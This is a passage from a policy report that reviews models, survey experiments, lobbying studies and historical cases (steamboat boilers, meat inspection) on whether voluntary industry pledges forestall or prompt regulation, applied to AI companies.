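| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 | 85 |

The pledge is stronger than the law whenever the discount factor is higher than the weight on public welfare. This is possible because the firm also saves the cost of lobbying, which in the second row is half of what the legislative route would cost it. The published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007), also concludes that unenforceable agreements can improve on legislation if lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily.

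A firm may also sign an agreement it does not intend to keep. If the law and the lobbying would cost it 100 and its discount factor is 0.8, delaying them by one period saves it 20 in present value. Every firm in the model is willing to sign some agreement, so the regulator cannot infer from a signature whether the firm will comply. Glachant assumes that the legislature will be just as able to act later. If Callander is right that a growing industry becomes harder to regulate, delay is worth more than 20 to the firm, and the threat of legislation that is meant to make it comply weakens each year.

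### When activists gain from a pledge

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds an activist group to the contest between the firm and the regulator, and lets each choose when to act. The firm can regulate itself at any time, the activists can spend resources to maintain a boycott, and the regulator may be able to impose a rule.

If there is no active regulator, the firm is worse off if it can regulate itself, because activists then have a reason to keep boycotting it until it changes its conduct. Boycotting a firm that could not change would be pointless.

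An active regulator reverses this result. The firm now regulates itself to avoid a public rule, which benefits the firm and harms the activists, who might otherwise have got the rule. In Egorov and Harstad's 2013 draft, activists now start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely. A safety group could therefore reasonably welcome a company's promise when Congress is deadlocked and attack the same promise when a state legislature is about to vote.

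Self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delay, because the regulator has a reason to wait in case the firm acts, and the firm has a reason to wait in case the regulator never acts. Egorov and Harstad say their predictions fit the fact that the United States has more activism and self-regulation while Europe has more public regulation. This is weak support, since the United States and Europe differ in many other ways that could produce the same pattern.

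### Pledges that make a law more likely

A pledge can also show that a law would be affordable. Officials often don't know what a rule would cost, and companies that oppose it have an incentive to exaggerate the cost. If one company follows the rule voluntarily and stays profitable, the others will find it harder to claim that the rule would ruin them.

Denicolò's model has two firms, one of which can comply more cheaply. The government would regulate if it knew that compliance was cheap, but at first it is too pessimistic about the cost to do so. The better-prepared firm would profit from a law whether or not compliance is cheap, so the government has no reason to believe its assurances that it is. To convince the government, the firm has to comply before the law requires it, which is expensive. The table shows the firm's profit per period in one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled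 so that it earns 100 when neither firm complies.

| | If compliance is cheap | If compliance is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm complies | 100 | 100 |
| Only the better-prepared firm complies | 100 | 56 |
| A law makes both firms comply | 156 | 127 |

If compliance is cheap, the firm loses nothing by complying early and gains 56 per period once the law passes. If compliance is expensive, the firm loses 44 at the start and gains 27 per period afterwards, so complying early is worthwhile only if the period under the law counts for more than 1.65 times as much as the period before. Above that ratio, the firm sometimes complies early even though compliance is expensive, which may mislead the government into passing a law that does more harm than good.

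In this example, the firm profits from the law only if its rival's costs rise by more than twice as much as its own. Kennard's two-firm model has the same threshold. Denicolò adds that the government must be undecided and that the firm must care enough about future profits. He accepts that these conditions are restrictive.

He offers Arco as an example. In 1992 California introduced gasoline rules that the refiners' association strongly opposed. Arco, the largest refiner, had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base the new standard on it. The industry became more concentrated after the rules took effect, so Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. DuPont also broke with other producers of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits while holding patents on the substitutes. These cases show that the mechanism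 is plausible, but not how common it is.

A company can want a law even if its pledge reveals nothing new. The firm in the first illustration spends 15 on its pledge, and a rival that spends nothing can undercut it. A law requiring every company to do what the firm has pledged would cost the firm nothing extra and the rival 15. The full law would cost the firm another 85. The firm therefore has reason to support a law that copies its pledge and to oppose a stricter one.

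### Free-riding in a divided industry

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so when a pledge makes the law less likely, companies that promised nothing benefit too. Suppose that five firms each face the law from the first illustration, and that each pledge cuts the law's probability by 0.08. If all five pledge, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and each firm expects to pay 32. But a firm that drops out expects to pay only 28, because the other four pledges still bring the probability down to 0.28. With these numbers, only one firm ends up pledging. It expects to pay about 59, the other four expect to pay 52 each, and the law still has a 0.52 probability of passing.

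A regulator can reduce free-riding by making each pledge decisive. If the probability of legislation stays at 0.6 until four firms have pledged and then drops to 0.2, none of the four will leave, because its expected cost would rise from 32 to 60. The fifth firm still stays out and has an expected cost of 20. This fits a result in the economics literature. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that will face an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. A trade association can also make the pledge a condition of membership, as the American chemical industry did with Responsible Care.

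A pledge is harder to sustain when the firms are very different. A promise that costs one developer 15 might cost another 60, and an open-model developer may be unable to promise to shut down every copy of its model, however much it spends. A firm that would profit from the law has no reason to help stop it, and if it stays out, the others have to do more to reduce the threat of legislation by the same amount. According to Glachant's summary of a 2003 model by Manzini and Mariotti, when several firms negotiate an agreement together, the one with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental controls largely determines the result. If everyone has to agree, including a reluctant firm is likely to weaken the promise.

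An industry may accept a weaker pledge to get more companies to join, since in experiments that Malhotra (2019) describes, the number of companies taking part affected support for a law more than how much they did. A divided industry can therefore make either a strong pledge that some firms refuse to join or a broad pledge that requires little, and neither option is attractive.

Most models of how voluntary commitments forestall legislation leave out the problem of getting firms to act collectively. Glachant treats a group of polluters as if it had already solved this problem, and Denicolò notes that such models typically assume that firms are alike or at least want the same thing. The models therefore fit a united industry best, and they probably overestimate how easily a divided one can avoid legislation.

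### When a pledge replaces a law

A pledge is most likely to replace a law when nearly all the firms join, their costs are similar, and they promise enough that the further gains from a law aren't worth fighting for. The threat of legislation also has to remain after the pledge is made, or firms have less reason to keep it. In the reformers' illustration, the firm could cut its pledge from 40 to 31 once the campaign had disbanded, because restarting the campaign would cost another 50.

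A pledge is more likely to lead to a law when compliance costs vary widely and officials are unsure whether a rule is affordable. It may also lead to one when companies that kept their promises are losing business to those that made none. The public should prefer a law whenever the legislature would pass one close to the ideal. Glachant's reasoning implies that the public should prefer a pledge only if lobbying would badly weaken the law and the companies are patient enough to keep their word.

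When companies make a pledge and no law follows, the record will not always show whether the pledge forestalled a law or the law never had a chance. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary programmes when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. An agency may also lack the legal power to do more. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) says that US policymakers increasingly rely on persuasion, and cites a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that Congress had not given the Environmental Protection Agency an authority it claimed.

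When a law follows a pledge, it is also unclear whether the pledge showed that the rule was affordable or was a failed attempt to prevent the law. Denicolò suggests looking at what the companies wanted. A company that pledged in order to avoid a law would prefer no law, while one that pledged to show that compliance was cheap may lobby for the law when a bill appears.

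## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens support for laws

Models of forestalling assume that people want a law less once companies have acted on their own. Researchers can test this by describing a voluntary programme in a survey and measuring whether support for a law falls. Experiments avoid a problem with historical cases, where companies tend to make pledges when a law is already likely.

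The most thorough test is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials. It found that fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups.

### Six laws and the promises offered instead

Respondents read one argument for a strict federal law and one against it, and said whether they wanted the law. They then answered the question again, this time supposing that companies had acted voluntarily. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives the wording for all six issues.

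| Issue | Proposed law | Strong promise | Weak promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic packaging | Ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | 70% recycled content | 30% recycled content |
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 20% |
| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 50 | At least 40 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2014 | Labels from 2020 |
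| Neonic insecticides, which may harm bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees | Training only |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 60% fewer bird deaths | 25% fewer bird deaths |

The weak promises were meant to be unimpressive. A minimum of 40 miles per gallon was close to the fuel standard already in force, and the insecticide training went only slightly beyond the labels the government already required.

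Each promise had a broad version, in which every company in the industry took part, and a narrow version, in which half took part and the rest changed nothing. For any one issue, each respondent saw either the strong or the weak promise, and saw its broad and narrow versions in random order.

### How much support fell

The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, who completed the survey in late 2013, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change. The first sample of officials, from 2015, had 923 people.

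The table shows the average change in support on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated from the results for each person's first, second and third issue.

| Group | All firms, strong promise | All firms, weak promise | Half of firms, strong promise | Half of firms, weak promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| Petition signers | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| Officials (2015) | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

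People answered on a seven-point scale, so one step equals about 17 points. A weak promise by the whole industry lowered the average Audubon affiliate's support for a law by a little less than one step, such as the step from strong to moderate support.

The 1,708 members of the public surveyed in April 2014 also became less supportive, and more so when every company joined. But they did not distinguish between strong and weak promises.

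When the whole industry took part, weak promises had 60% to 75% of the effect that strong ones did in reducing support for regulation among activists and officials. This suggests that a company need not deliver most of a law's benefit before reformers give up on the law. An industry that wanted only to reduce demand for regulation would do better to recruit its last few holdouts than to promise more.

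The design may exaggerate this a little. Respondents could easily tell that "all" is more than "half", but if they read only that packaging would have 30% recycled content, they had no easy way to know whether that was a lot. If they had seen 30% and 70% side by side, the strength of the promise might have mattered more.

The order in which people read about the two levels of participation affected their answers. Audubon affiliates who first read about an industry-wide pledge did not change their support when they then read about one covering half the industry. Those who read the half-industry version first lowered their support by 3 points for a weak pledge and 6 for a strong one. The order made about as much difference to petition signers and slightly less to the officials surveyed in 2015. In real politics, people rarely hear about a partial pledge straight after a complete one, so it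 is probably slightly too strong to say that half-participation has no effect.

Asking people for their opinion before telling them about the promise might also have changed how they reacted. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with two more experiments, each on about 2,000 adults, in which some people skipped the first question. The effects were about the same.

### The cost of one holdout

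A second survey of officials, in October 2016, is the most useful for understanding a divided industry. It had 608 respondents and varied participation in finer steps. The results, averaged over the four issues each official considered, were:

| Share of the industry taking part | Change in officials' support for the law |
|---|---|
| 50% | −3 |
| 55% | −1 |
| 75% | −5 |
| 95% | −8 |
| 100% | −13 |

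The effect was more than a third smaller when 95% of the industry took part than when all of it did. The reduction varied by issue. For cars, support for the law fell by 15 points with full participation and 6 points with 95%, while for plastic packaging it fell by 11 and 10. Some of that variation is probably chance, because there were so few respondents at each level, but support fell furthest with full participation on all four issues.

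A single company can therefore do a lot to sustain demand for a law by refusing to sign, even if it never supports the law or comments on it. But if firms know that officials respond mainly to complete participation, each has more reason to join, as it does when a regulator makes every pledge decisive.

Full participation has no obvious definition in AI. An official might see the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments as the whole frontier industry, or might think of the many developers that never signed.

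### When a company's example raises support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached a different result. They tested whether a company's announcement of a change, such as switching to cage-free eggs, leads people to conclude that the private sector is handling the problem or persuades them that there is a problem and that it needs a law. Over two studies, they found that announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on the reader's political orientation.

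Four differences in design could explain why the results diverge.

Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what the company was already doing. In the environmental experiments, by contrast, the law went much further than the promise and was often of another kind, such as a ban on genetically modified food when companies had offered labels. A company that sells cage-free eggs shows that a cage-free law is practical, whereas labeling food gives people a milder alternative to a ban without showing that a ban is practical.

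The two studies also differed in the number of companies involved. The American Bar Foundation's project page for *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes the research in terms of individual firms, such as McDonald's and a major energy company. One firm's action leaves most of an industry unchanged, and Malhotra and colleagues found that action by even half an industry had little effect on support. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a single firm's example could persuade people if its action does not reassure them.

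A well-known name may also have its own effect. People have opinions about McDonald's and may treat its decision as advice from a source they trust or dislike. It is harder to have feelings about "all food and beverage manufacturers." This might partly explain why political orientation mattered.

Finally, people in the environmental survey usually learned about the case for a law before any promise was mentioned. That had already drawn their attention to the problem, so the promise had less chance to do so.

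If the difference between the laws matters most, the same AI pledge could have opposite effects on support for two bills. A developer that voluntarily publishes its safety framework might increase support for a law requiring every developer to publish one, but reduce support for licensing. An experiment could test this by describing the same pledge to everyone and randomly varying which law they are asked about.

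### AI experiments without a pledge

No published survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an AI company's pledge weakens support for laws. Researchers have instead varied the type of regulation proposed or how they describe AI, and pollsters have asked people to choose between mandatory and voluntary rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using a conjoint design, in which people chose between paired proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from government or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

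People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Their preference for government over technology firms was about a quarter as large, and it appeared only in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When the proposal concerned AI at work, people across the seven countries were indifferent between government and firms.

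These results suggest that many people would accept a company-written rule that seemed likely to keep them safe. Forestalling could work under that condition, but the results don't show that it would. The question was who should develop the regulation, and the government could still enforce a rule that technology firms wrote. Participants also didn't read about any promise that companies had actually made.

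Respondents show a much larger preference for government when asked directly. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 65% chose required government review of the most capable models and 22% chose voluntary review. Respondents also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. The difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment is smaller partly because both proposals came from the same kind of author in about 43% of pairs, which pulls the average difference towards zero. People may also find it easier to reject the word "voluntary" in a poll than a specific promise that sounds adequate.

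The same poll includes a comparison similar to the environmental experiments. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. When the data centre came with AI safety and security requirements, support for the ban fell 19 points, to 38%. But this milder option was itself a set of rules, and the poll did not offer a version in which the company only promised to be careful.

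*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies. A company's pledge is also a positive message, but readers may doubt a company's promise about its own conduct more than a general claim about technology.

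Americans seem inclined to doubt AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure. This doubt could make a company's pledge less reassuring, and it could equally make its endorsement of a law less persuasive.

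It is less clear whether distrust of companies increases support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) finds that the relationship depends on whether the analysis includes perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg find no significant relationship. Both results are correlational, so neither shows how support for regulation would change if a pledge made people trust a company more.

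Endorsements by AI executives may divide people politically, as corporate announcements did in Dana and Nadler's study. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested messages that cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The consultancy rewrote the script for its second round, and by then the full extent of the Hugging Face attack had come to light. This was a message test for a campaign and did not include a randomised comparison of an incident with an endorsement, so it cannot show which changes more minds.

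### From a survey answer to a statute

The environmental surveys tested voluntary action under better conditions than it usually faces. Respondents had to assume that every company took the promised steps, though real companies can sign a pledge and do nothing. They heard no campaigner call the promise inadequate, and they answered immediately, before any company could break it. These features probably make the measured effects larger than those of a real pledge that reformers attack from the first day. But a real pledge also has advantages that a survey leaves out, such as lobbyists who repeat it to legislators for years.

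The results for officials need particular care because few of those invited responded, and most who did worked in local government and have no vote on a federal ban on plastic packaging. About 9% of those invited completed the first survey and 6% the second. Federal officials made up 11% of the first sample (about 100 people) and 6% of the second (fewer than 40). In the first survey, however, the effects did not vary much between levels of government.

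Expressing support in a survey also takes little effort, while passing a law takes work. A 14-point fall in support might leave most people in favour of a bill but still lead the few who were organising for it to spend their time on something else. The results for activists are therefore more relevant than those for the general public, even though activists have no formal power. Even steady majority support may achieve little. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet in the same month two House members proposed their three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

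## Statistical studies of which firms back regulation and how legislators vote

Besides running survey experiments on what people say they want, researchers have studied what companies and legislators do, such as how much a company spends on lobbying or how a member of Congress votes. Much of this work concerns one bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which would have limited US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit (cap and trade).

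The bill split several industries. The aluminium producer Alcoa campaigned for it, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. Alcoa had helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, a business group that published its own draft law. According to Kennard, the House bill followed that draft closely.

### Which companies lobbied for the climate bill

In Kennard's model, a firm gains from regulation only if it can comply much more cheaply than its rivals. To test this, she collected data on 8,216 publicly traded US companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill.

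Nobody knows what a law that never took effect would have cost each company, so Kennard used location as a rough guide. Firms in areas that burn a lot of coal for electricity could expect larger cost increases. For each company, she calculated the share of its competitors in postal areas with above-median coal use. A second measure used areas with coal reserves.

When either measure was one standard deviation above its average, the probability that a company lobbied for the bill was higher by about 70% of the overall rate. If 1% of companies normally lobbied for it, the share would rise to 1.7%. The relative effect is large, but most companies with vulnerable competitors would still not lobby for it.

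Kennard warns that the result is only a correlation. She controls for each company's own location, market share and productivity, among other things, but a company whose rivals are in coal country may differ from those rivals in ways she didn't measure. Its managers might live among people who favour climate policy, for instance, and support the bill for that reason. Share prices offer some separate evidence that the bill would have created winners. After the House passed it, manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of companies did better.

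Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016) studied lobbying spending rather than support for regulation. In *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, they matched the emissions of 1,141 companies with federal lobbying reports from 2006 to 2009. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to lobby on climate change. Among those that lobbied, spending was highest at the two extremes of emissions and lowest at about 0.80 million tons a year. They estimated that a company emitting ten times that amount, or a tenth of it, would spend about $1.6 million a year more than a company at that level. The average for companies that lobbied was $2.3 million.

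Delmas and colleagues conclude that clean firms were competing with dirty ones for influence. But they infer each company's position from its emissions, because lobbying reports don't have to state it. Their main example of a clean firm is the California utility PG&E, which openly supported cap and trade and spent $27 million on lobbying in 2008, almost as much as ExxonMobil. PG&E was clean for a utility, but it emitted about five times the amount at which lobbying spending was lowest, which puts it on the dirty side of the study's curve.

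The spending figures are also approximate, because the study counted all the money in any lobbying report that mentioned climate change, including any spent on other issues. The pattern held among companies in the five most polluting sectors, so it doesn't come only from banks and other companies with naturally low emissions. The study is good evidence that some low emitters spent heavily on lobbying, but weaker evidence that they wanted regulation.

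### How local companies affected the House vote

The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. It would have failed if four supporters had switched sides, so even slight influence from businesses could have decided the result.

*Who Governs Climate Change?* (2025) compares these votes with data on the businesses in each congressional district. Representatives from districts with more carbon-intensive firms were less likely to support the bill, while those from districts with more clean-technology firms were more likely to. Conservative representatives responded more strongly to local business. Mobilised public opinion could reduce this influence.

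Districts with many coal plants also have different voters from districts with many solar companies, so the voters, rather than the companies, might explain the result. To separate the two, the study uses the shale fracking boom. Its method, a Bartik-style instrument, generally combines a nationwide change with each area's existing mix of industries to predict where the change will have the most effect. Geology and new technology largely determined where fracking grew, so local opinion about climate policy is unlikely to have caused the growth. If representatives from those places became less supportive of climate policy, their local companies are a more likely cause.

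This reasoning fails if fracking affected votes in some other way. Fracking also brought jobs and royalties to residents, who could have turned against the bill without any company lobbying them. The study calls its findings "plausibly causal", which seems fair.

Other studies examine campaign donations. *Another avenue of action* (Ard, 2017) found that donations from industries opposed to climate action lowered the odds of a pro-environment vote, after accounting for differences between districts and periods. *Corporate Capture of Congress in Carbon Politics* (Gao and Huang) found that politicians who received more from carbon-emitting firms were more likely to cast climate-sceptic votes. But companies may simply give to politicians who already agree with them. The evidence on local firms is less open to this objection, because companies seldom move to reward a representative who agrees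 with them.

Final votes also don't show earlier fights over a bill's contents. MapLight's *How Money Watered Down the Climate Bill* (2009) reports that the climate bill changed substantially before it reached the House floor, and that members tended to support changes that would benefit groups that had given them money. A member could help weaken the bill, vote for it, and still be counted as a supporter of regulation in a dataset of final votes.

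The Senate never voted on the bill, although large companies had supplied the model for it and some had lobbied hard for it. Divisions within the industry may have helped it pass the House, but they weren't enough to make it law.

### When business is united

Business can also lose when it is united. In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith examined US lawmaking since the Second World War and found that business loses legislative battles unless the public supports it. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention, so voters learn enough about them to hold legislators to account. Smith concludes that corporations gain most when they work with organisations such as think tanks to change what Americans believe government should do.

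Smith's finding doesn't show that unity causes defeat, because a popular bill that threatens many companies gives them a reason to unite, and its popularity could explain both the unity and the loss. The finding also concerns business as a whole. If every frontier developer opposed an audit requirement while banks and retailers ignored it, the case would be closer to Olson's, in which a small, well-organised group defeats an inattentive public.

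Studies of votes also miss bills that nobody introduces. Suppose legislators consider ten bills that business opposes, but drop six because they expect to lose. If three of the remaining four pass, a study of votes would find that business lost 75% of the time, though it stopped seven of the ten bills. Introduced bills, such as Utah's HB 286, can also die without a vote that shows who stopped them.

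### Positions that companies can hide

Trade associations make it hard to tell what individual companies want. The US Chamber of Commerce spent more than $60 million in 2008 lobbying against climate legislation, more than twice as much as any single company in the study by Delmas and colleagues. The Chamber doesn't have to disclose how much each member contributed. PG&E was a member until 2009, when it left over the Chamber's opposition to carbon limits. In a Marketplace radio report (Eaton 2009), the Chamber's head of government affairs said his members disagreed on every issue before Congress. Researchers who treat the Chamber's position as the view of business would miss those disagreements.

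A lack of lobbying is also ambiguous, because firms that favour regulation may stay quiet when the government opposes it. Kennard's model predicts this, and she finds no evidence of significant lobbying by companies that favoured climate regulation under President George W. Bush, whose administration opposed it.

Opponents of regulation can influence officials even when there is no vote for researchers to study. The Global Climate Coalition, an oil industry group, lobbied the Bush administration against the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty. According to notes released under a freedom-of-information request, Paula Dobriansky, a senior State Department official, confirmed to the group that "Potus rejected Kyoto in part based on input from you."

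### Who wanted AI rules in Europe

One of the best sources on what companies and other groups wanted from AI regulation is a public consultation the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the EU AI Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents they could not identify.

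Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They used the same scale for six possible legal requirements, including human oversight and record-keeping. The table gives each group's estimated average rating.

| Group | Responses | Concern about AI | Importance of legal requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
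| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Unions, public authorities and others | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group supported binding rules in general, though business scored about 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than the rest. The scale probably understates the disagreement, because someone who wanted basic record-keeping and someone who wanted strict licensing could both choose 5.

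The 52 technology companies and associations gave legal requirements an average rating of 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They seemed less worried about AI on average, but their views also varied more, so the averages can hide divisions within the industry. The technology category covered far more than frontier developers, so little can be inferred about those developers in particular.

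The gap between business and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Business support for legal requirements fell from about 4.4 at the bottom of a ten-point index of sector strength to about 4.1 at the top. This fits Callander's argument that regulation becomes harder as an industry grows, but the study compares countries at one time and doesn't follow them as their industries grow.

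Respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent everyone with an interest in AI. And a company can say that human oversight is important without committing to anything. When the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. The signatories didn't necessarily work for the companies that answered in 2020, but their letter shows that general support for regulation is a poor guide to what businesses will accept in a particular law.

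### What companies tell US regulators

Before making a rule, US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules or requests for information. They left out mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, then counted the sources each remaining comment cited.

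For comments of typical length, businesses cited about 4 sources and universities nearly 10. Civil-society groups and government bodies also cited more than twice as many as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies using comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence.

Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual companies did, and government sources 2.3 times as often. Companies may leave the detailed legal argument to their associations, in which case their own comments understate what the industry gives regulators.

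A count of citations also misses what regulators may need most from a developer, such as the results of private safety tests, which may have no published source to cite. But a comment with dozens of citations might include only research that favours its author's position. The study didn't examine how commenters used their sources, so it can't test Callander's hope that rival firms will reveal what they know.

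It also does not measure whether comments changed any rules, partly because many of the proceedings have not produced a rule. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited public comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups.

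## Historical cases: boilers, food and drugs

Historical cases let us trace a political fight over years, while votes and lobbying reports record it at one moment. We can therefore see whether the supposed causes came before the law and how they led to it.

Case tracing, which political scientists usually call process tracing, starts by asking what each theory predicts at each step. If a disaster caused a law, the bill should have stalled before the disaster and advanced soon after it, and some legislators who had blocked it should have changed sides. If companies obtained the law for their own benefit, they should have asked for it before public anger made it politically risky to oppose. Researchers then look for these steps in drafts, letters and votes. A disaster that came after the decisive vote cannot have caused the law, so that timing would rule out the first theory. A letter in which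 an official plans to use a disaster to pass the bill would be strong evidence for it.

Studying only the campaigns that won can mislead. Suppose 20 disasters strike an industry and four lead to laws. Someone who studies the four laws will find a disaster before each and may conclude that disasters produce laws, although 16 of the 20 led to no law. *The Study of Policy Development* (2005) makes the related criticism that scholars explain particular outcomes without making clear how their studies fit together. The campaigns over boilers, meat, food and drugs all ended in a statute, but most failed several times first, and those failures provide some of the unsuccessful cases needed for comparison.

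### Steamboat boilers

Boiler explosions were a regular hazard of travel on American rivers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

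Congress reacted to individual disasters, but at first it passed no law. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but the bill that followed soon failed. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. An 1832 bill for federal inspections also failed.

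The early fight over regulation divided parties more than firms. Supporters tended to be Whigs, while opponents tended to be Democrats who said regulation would violate property rights. Most steamboats belonged to small partnerships, so one owner's change of mind probably could not have decided the result. The reformers' most useful allies were two Democratic presidents, Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren, who disagreed with much of their own party. The Senate passed a bill in early 1838 at Van Buren's urging. The House acted after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing 151 people.

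The resulting law was weak. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, describes its rules as loosely worded and explains that the local federal judge appointed each port's inspectors. Each inspector decided for himself what counted as safe, and many of the people who understood boilers had money invested in them.

Three things changed before Congress tried again. Inspectors and passengers had lived for 14 years with a law that did not stop explosions. Technical knowledge spread, because in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, compared with 500 copies of the original report. Around 1850, better water gauges and a pump that worked while the boat was docked came into wide use, which made strict standards easier to meet.

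Another run of disasters followed. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, says that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. That figure looks too high, because Langlois and colleagues' rates imply 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852 and 150 in 1851. At least 70 people also died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson in July 1852, and Congress passed the law 33 days later.

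According to Boston Review, the 1852 act set standards for boiler pressure and testing and required pilots and engineers to hold federal licences. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system. The table shows average explosion rates on the western rivers before and after each law, calculated from Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
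| 1833–37, before the first law | 22.5 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 10.1 |
| 1847–51, before the second law | 8.8 |
| 1853–57, after the second law | 2.4 |

The rate more than halved after 1838, but it had been falling since the 1820s without any federal law. In their statistical analysis, Langlois and colleagues find that only the 1852 act had an effect of its own. Even that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the new pumps and gauges, though the act sped up the use of gauges by requiring them. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

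The figures also show how a focusing event works. Deaths per mile travelled peaked in 1830, when Congress only paid for research. By 1852, when it passed the strict law, the rate was about a tenth as high. But traffic had grown about fortyfold since 1825, so there were still many disasters for newspapers to report. Langlois and colleagues quote an earlier historian's view that legislators responded less to relative risk than to "the shock of individual disasters".

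This explanation is a little too simple. At least two boilers exploded on the western rivers every year from 1825 to 1860, so a law passed at any time in that period would have followed an explosion. The case that the *Moselle* explosion led to the law is stronger, because that explosion caused more than half of the 282 deaths in 1838 and happened after a bill had already passed one chamber.

### Meat inspection

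In the 1880s refrigerated railway cars allowed large packers in Chicago and other midwestern cities to slaughter cattle centrally and send the beef east. Local butchers lost business. They joined cattlemen in claiming that the beef was unsafe and called for inspection. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, find little evidence that the beef poisoned many people.

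The large packers also supported the resulting 1891 law, because inspection helped them win customers abroad. Foreign buyers could trust a government inspector more easily than a packer's own assurance. The butchers, by contrast, backed the law because they hoped it would slow the trade in shipped beef.

A much stronger law came in 1906, after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago packing plants. Sinclair wanted readers to be angry about the treatment of immigrant workers, but they were angrier about "potted chicken" that contained no chicken and sour meat that workers rubbed with soda to remove the smell.

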